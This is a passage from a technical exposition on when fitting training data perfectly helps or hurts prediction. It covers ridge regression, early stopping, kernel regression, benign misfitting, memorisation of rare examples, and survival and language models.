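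The amount of error that perfect fit adds doesn't determine whether restricting the fit would improve prediction. Interpolation with the Laplace kernel in 100 dimensions adds error equal to about 1% of the noise variance, so perfect fit is nearly harmless there, but a well-chosen penalty could still remove some of that error. In some other kernel problems, fitting the noise adds appreciable error, but any penalty would increase the error further.

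### What a tuned penalty gains

The case for restriction is cleanest in linear regression. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, studied ridge regression with $p$ independent, normally distributed variables of variance 1. Let $g_1,\dots,g_p$ be the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, which measure how much the training inputs vary in each direction, and let $b=r^2/p$ be the average squared true coefficient. The excess error at new inputs is then the average, over draws of the inputs, of

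$$\sum_{i=1}^p\frac{b\lambda^2+\sigma^2g_i}{(g_i+\lambda)^2},$$

where the first part of each term is squared bias and the second is variance. The derivative of one term with respect to the penalty $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{2g_i\,(b\lambda-\sigma^2)}{(g_i+\lambda)^3}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is negative whenever there is any noise, so a small penalty always lowers the error. Every term with $g_i>0$ reaches its minimum at the same place, which makes the best penalty

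$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2}{b}=\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{r^2}.$$

It is the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient, and it does not depend on the number of observations.

In a noisy case with $r^2=\sigma^2=1$ and twice as many coefficients as observations, say 200 and 100, the large-sample formulas of Hastie and colleagues give an excess error of 1.50 for the perfect fit, which uses no penalty. This is worse than ignoring the data and always predicting zero, which gives 1.00. The best penalty, 200, lowers the excess error to 0.78.

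A tuned penalty also removes the peak. The table returns to the regression with $r^2=5$ and $\sigma^2=1$.

| Coefficients per observation | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Without a penalty, going from 110 observations to 200 roughly tripled the error of the model with 220 coefficients. With the best penalty, the extra data lower the error from 3.11 to 1.98. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with the best penalty, adding an observation never raises the expected error, whatever the sample size. At $\lambda^*$ each term of the sum equals $\sigma^2/(g_i+\lambda^*)$, and adding an observation can raise the $g_i$ but never lower them, so no term can increase.

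They proved a similar result for models that use a growing number of random combinations of the inputs. For neural networks they had only experiments, in which they trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 for a million steps each, without adding wrong labels. Networks with little or no weight decay showed double descent. When they picked the best weight decay for each width, test error fell almost steadily as width increased, though no single value was best at every width.

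*More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to random-feature regression on any target function. With the best penalty, adding data or features never raises the error. The formulas treat the features as Gaussian, and the result needs some such assumption. Nakkiran and colleagues built a two-variable problem in which one variable has noise-free labels and the other, which is rarer, has very noisy ones. Ridge regression applies one penalty to both, and its best expected error rises from below 8.157 with one observation to above 8.179 with two. The rise is tiny, but it shows that more data can raise the error even with the best penalty when the noise depends on the input.

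An analyst does not know $r^2$ or $\sigma^2$, so the best penalty has to come from the data. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for uncorrelated variables, leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty whose error approaches that of the best one. They also give a shortcut for the perfect fit, whose training errors are all zero and therefore useless for tuning. With $K=XX^\top$, the error that the minimum-norm solution would make on observation $i$, had it not seen it, is

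$$\frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}.$$

One can therefore compare perfect and penalised fits without refitting either of them $n$ times.

### Stopping early

Early stopping restricts fit by limiting training time. In least squares, gradient descent from zero learns fastest in the directions where the inputs vary most. After time $t$ it has learned a share $1-e^{-tg}$ of the fit in a direction with eigenvalue $g$, while ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ learns a share $g/(g+\lambda)$. Both shares rise from 0 to 1 as $g$ grows, so the two methods behave alike. In the noisy case above, the best stopping time gives an excess error of about 0.78, which matches the best ridge penalty to two decimals.

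The evidence for neural networks is less clear. Simon and colleagues cite two studies, one by Mallinar and colleagues, which observed that training real deep networks to zero error harms prediction when the labels are noisy enough. In experiments by Kubo and colleagues, as in several earlier studies, networks began to fit the wrong labels only after the correct ones, so stopping training early could have prevented them from fitting most of the wrong labels.

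Such a stop would have kept the smallest network's test loss lower. For the middle network, it would have saved nearly all of the computation with little harm to predictions. The largest network's test loss fell again without a stop, but only after thousands of extra epochs.

Belkin, Ma and Mandal fitted kernel machines to noisy labels and found that early stopping helped only slightly, though they measured classification error, not squared error.

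### When the noise is low

All this supports restricting fit, but it doesn't settle how far to restrict it. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) shows that a common rule of thumb is wrong for linear regression with more variables than observations. The rule is to stop fitting once the training error has fallen to the noise level, on the grounds that any further reduction must come from fitting noise.

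They asked how much prediction error a method must accept if it leaves a given amount of training error. As the noise variance $\sigma^2$ goes to zero, the best possible predictor has a training error of about

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2+1-1/\gamma},$$

where $\gamma=p/n$ and the true coefficients have total squared length 1. With $\sigma^2=0.01$ and $\gamma=2$, that is 0.0002, or 2% of the noise variance. Methods that leave much more than this predict worse, and beyond a certain multiple of $\sigma^4$ their extra prediction error grows at least in proportion to their training error.

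The best penalty is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so the share of each label it leaves unfitted is also roughly proportional to $\sigma^2$. The training error is the square of that share, so it is roughly proportional to $\sigma^4$. When the labels are nearly all signal, a larger penalty discards far more signal than noise.

Here are the excess errors for two noise levels, again with two coefficients per observation and $r^2=1$:

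| Noise variance | Perfect fit | Best ridge penalty | Training error at best penalty | Ridge with training error equal to the noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.5100 | 0.5096 | 0.0002 | 0.521 |

At high noise, stopping at the noise level adds little prediction error, while fitting perfectly adds a lot. At low noise, perfect fit predicts better than stopping at the noise level, but the differences are small because most of the error is bias from having too few observations. Even then, the best predictor is a ridge fit. Cheng and colleagues show that exact interpolation is always slightly worse, by about $\sigma^4/\big(\gamma(1-1/\gamma)^3\big)$, which is 0.0004 here. Although their title refers to memorising, their theorem requires fitting well below the noise, not fitting perfectly.

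The result assumes independent noise, true coefficients drawn at random with no favoured direction, and inputs whose variances differ between directions by at most a bounded factor. It covers linear estimators, and all estimators if the noise and the coefficients are Gaussian. It is uninformative for kernel regression, where the variances fall towards zero. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that perfect fit looks harmless on standard benchmarks because the people who build data sets such as ImageNet often leave out images on which annotators disagree, so few noisy labels remain to be fitted.

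### When the best penalty is zero

When the variables are uncorrelated and the labels are noisy, a small penalty improves predictions, as the derivative above shows. But that calculation assumes the signal is spread evenly over all directions. If the signal lies mainly in the directions where the inputs vary most, the directions where they vary little already act as a penalty, which may be large enough that adding any more makes predictions worse.

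This built-in penalty is enough on its own when a few hidden quantities drive both the label and the inputs. Hastie and colleagues found that, in this case, the best added penalty tends to zero when there are many more variables than observations, even though the labels are noisy.

Simon and colleagues found an exact condition for kernel ridge regression. They assume that the variances of the kernel's features fall like $i^{-\alpha}$ and the squared coefficients of the true function fall like $i^{-\beta}$. A large $\beta$ means a simple target, with little signal in the weaker features. Let $e_0$ be the test error of the perfect fit when the labels have no noise. As the sample grows, the best training error becomes negligible next to the test error if and only if

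$$\frac{\sigma^2}{e_0}\le\frac{\beta-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} .$$

So the target must be at least as simple as the kernel assumes ($\beta\ge\alpha$), and the noise must be small compared with the error that would remain without it. With $\alpha=1.5$ and $\beta=2$, the right-hand side is 0.67. The best fit then depends on the noise as follows.

| Noise variance divided by $e_0$ | Best training error as a share of test error |
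|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 38% |

In the first row, perfect fit predicts best, even though it adds half the noise variance to the test error by multiplying the contribution of the noise by $\alpha$. Simon and colleagues call such overfitting *obligatory*, because any penalty large enough to avoid it would add more error by losing signal than it removed by suppressing noise. For example, leaving the training error half as large as the test error raises the test error by at least about 6%.

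The condition is harder to meet as data accumulate. With $\beta=2$, $e_0$ falls like $1/n$, while the noise in real labels stays constant. If $e_0$ is 0.03 at 1,000 observations and the noise variance is 0.02, the ratio of noise variance to $e_0$ is 0.67 and perfect fit is just about best. At 2,000 observations the ratio is 1.33, and a penalty helps. Simon and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by letting the noise shrink along with $e_0$, and they acknowledge that with fixed noise a model eventually cannot gain from overfitting. They also rely on the Gaussian approximation for the kernel's features.

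Their experiments suggest that image benchmarks satisfy the condition. They ran kernel regression on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a kernel that corresponds to a very wide convolutional network. On all three, the lowest test error came with almost no penalty. Once they added label noise, the lowest test error came with some training error, and the two exponents, measured beforehand, predicted the shape of the error curve well. This is good evidence that perfect fit can be the best choice on clean images, for that kernel at those sample sizes.

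### Fitting the training data badly on purpose

The built-in penalty can also be too strong. Simon and colleagues note that whenever the noise is strictly below their limit, a negative penalty would do even better. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) describe an extreme case they call *benign misfitting*, in which a model predicts well only if it fits its training data worse than a model that always outputs zero.

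One training point is enough to see how. Its input has a signal coordinate equal to $\sqrt{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is now the variance of the signal, and $d$ nuisance coordinates with total squared length $d$. The label is 1. Linear methods that start from zero can only learn a multiple $\eta$ of the training input, which gives

$$\text{training error}=\big((\gamma+d)\eta-1\big)^2,\qquad \text{test error}=(\gamma\eta-1)^2+d\eta^2 .$$

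Let $\gamma=100$ and $d=1{,}000$. The perfect fit has $\eta=1/1{,}100$ and a test error of 0.83, because most of its prediction at the training point comes from the nuisance coordinates, which don't help at new inputs. The best choice is $\eta=1/110$, which has a test error of 0.09 but predicts 10 instead of 1 at the training point, a squared error of 81. This is equivalent to a ridge penalty of $-990$, so a positive penalty or early stopping would give a higher test error than the perfect fit.

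The effect appears when the number of training points $n$ is well above $d/\gamma^2$ and well below $d/\gamma$. In this range, stochastic gradient descent reaches the good solution if it sees each example once and takes large steps. Training would diverge at the same step size if it revisited the examples.

The misfit comes from the shortage of data relative to nuisance variables, not from label noise, which this model doesn't have. The training points are artificial because their nuisance parts are exactly perpendicular and equal in length, but Ranade and Sahai state that the effect persists in a companion paper that draws training and test data from the same distribution. They also show that a nonlinear method can avoid the need to misfit. The paper proves that low training error can be the wrong target, but leaves open whether this is true for any practical model.

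### Rare examples

In the arguments so far, anything a model fits beyond the general pattern counts as noise. Feldman (2019) points out in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that much of it may be rare cases. A collection of bird photographs contains many species, poses and lighting conditions, and some combinations appear only once. A model cannot infer the label of such a *singleton* from the rest of the data, so if it does not memorise the label, it will get similar cases wrong later.

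Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. A tenth of all future cases come from 100 kinds with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 each, and another tenth from 10,000 kinds with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 each. The training set will contain about 37 singletons (kinds that appear exactly once) from the first group and 99 from the second. Memorising the 37 covers 3.7% of future cases, and memorising the 99 covers only 0.1%. But singletons from the two groups look the same, so the learner must memorise all of them to cover the 3.7%.

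The cost of not fitting a singleton is therefore its expected frequency, given that it appeared once:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. Feldman proves that a learner's error exceeds the best possible by at least $\tau_1$ times the number of singletons it fails to fit. His numerical case has 50,000 kinds, with the $i$th most common having a frequency proportional to $1/i$, and 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one left unfitted costs about $0.47/n$. With ten classes, a learner that ignores them all has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%.

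The theorem assumes that the learner has no prior information about which kinds are common and cannot infer a singleton's label from the other examples. For continuous inputs, it also assumes that fitting one example improves predictions for others of its kind. If most singletons resemble something common, or if few kinds have a frequency near $1/n$, not fitting the singletons increases error on new data only slightly.

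Feldman's argument supports perfect fit only when the labels are correct. When some are wrong, the learner should still memorise a singleton's label if that label is the most likely to be right, though it will sometimes memorise a mistake. But if a mislabelled example belongs to a kind with many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. The best learner would then fit singletons and leave some mislabelled examples of common kinds unfitted.

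Some of his practical evidence comes from *differentially private* training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. With one such method, models reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% without it. Private training also adds noise, so not all of the gap comes from failing to memorise rare cases. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later studies supported the account on images and text, but that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

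Feldman uses the theorem to explain why limiting fit, through privacy constraints or model compression, raises error more for less frequent groups in a population. Average test error can hide this difference.

### Survival models and language models

Most of these results use squared error. Many models are instead trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the observed outcome. This loss reaches zero only when that probability is 1. If the outcome is a fair coin flip, a model that answers 50% has an expected loss of 0.69, while one that has learned to give 99% to the side it saw in training has an expected loss of 2.31.

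Liu, Cai and Li (2025), in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, studied neural networks that predict the time until an event such as death, using data in which some patients leave the study before the event. On synthetic data, the training loss of all four models they tested approached its lower limit as the networks grew. The test loss of one model showed a clear second descent but levelled off above that of the best small network. Another had a weaker second descent, and the other two dipped briefly and then rose sharply. They attribute much of this behaviour to the loss function, which can approach its lower limit only as the weights grow without bound. They conclude that overfitting should not be regarded as benign in survival models. On their evidence, a smaller network predicts better, much as shallower trees do when the signal is weak.

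Language models are trained with the same kind of loss to predict each word or word fragment from the text before it. Several continuations are usually possible, so even a perfect model would have a loss well above zero. Pretraining typically makes one or a few passes over a very large body of text and does not bring the loss near zero, although the models do memorise some passages word for word. On the first pass each batch of text is new to the model, so the loss on that batch, measured before the update, estimates out-of-sample error. A model that does well after a single pass has not come close to fitting its training data perfectly, so its success is no evidence that perfect fit is harmless.

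The question matters again when developers run short of text and train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that, for a fixed amount of computation, up to about four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as fresh text, but further passes eventually stopped helping. Also in 2023, Xue and colleagues found that repetition made models worse and that most standard regularisers helped little. Dropout helped more, but it needed careful tuning as the models grew.
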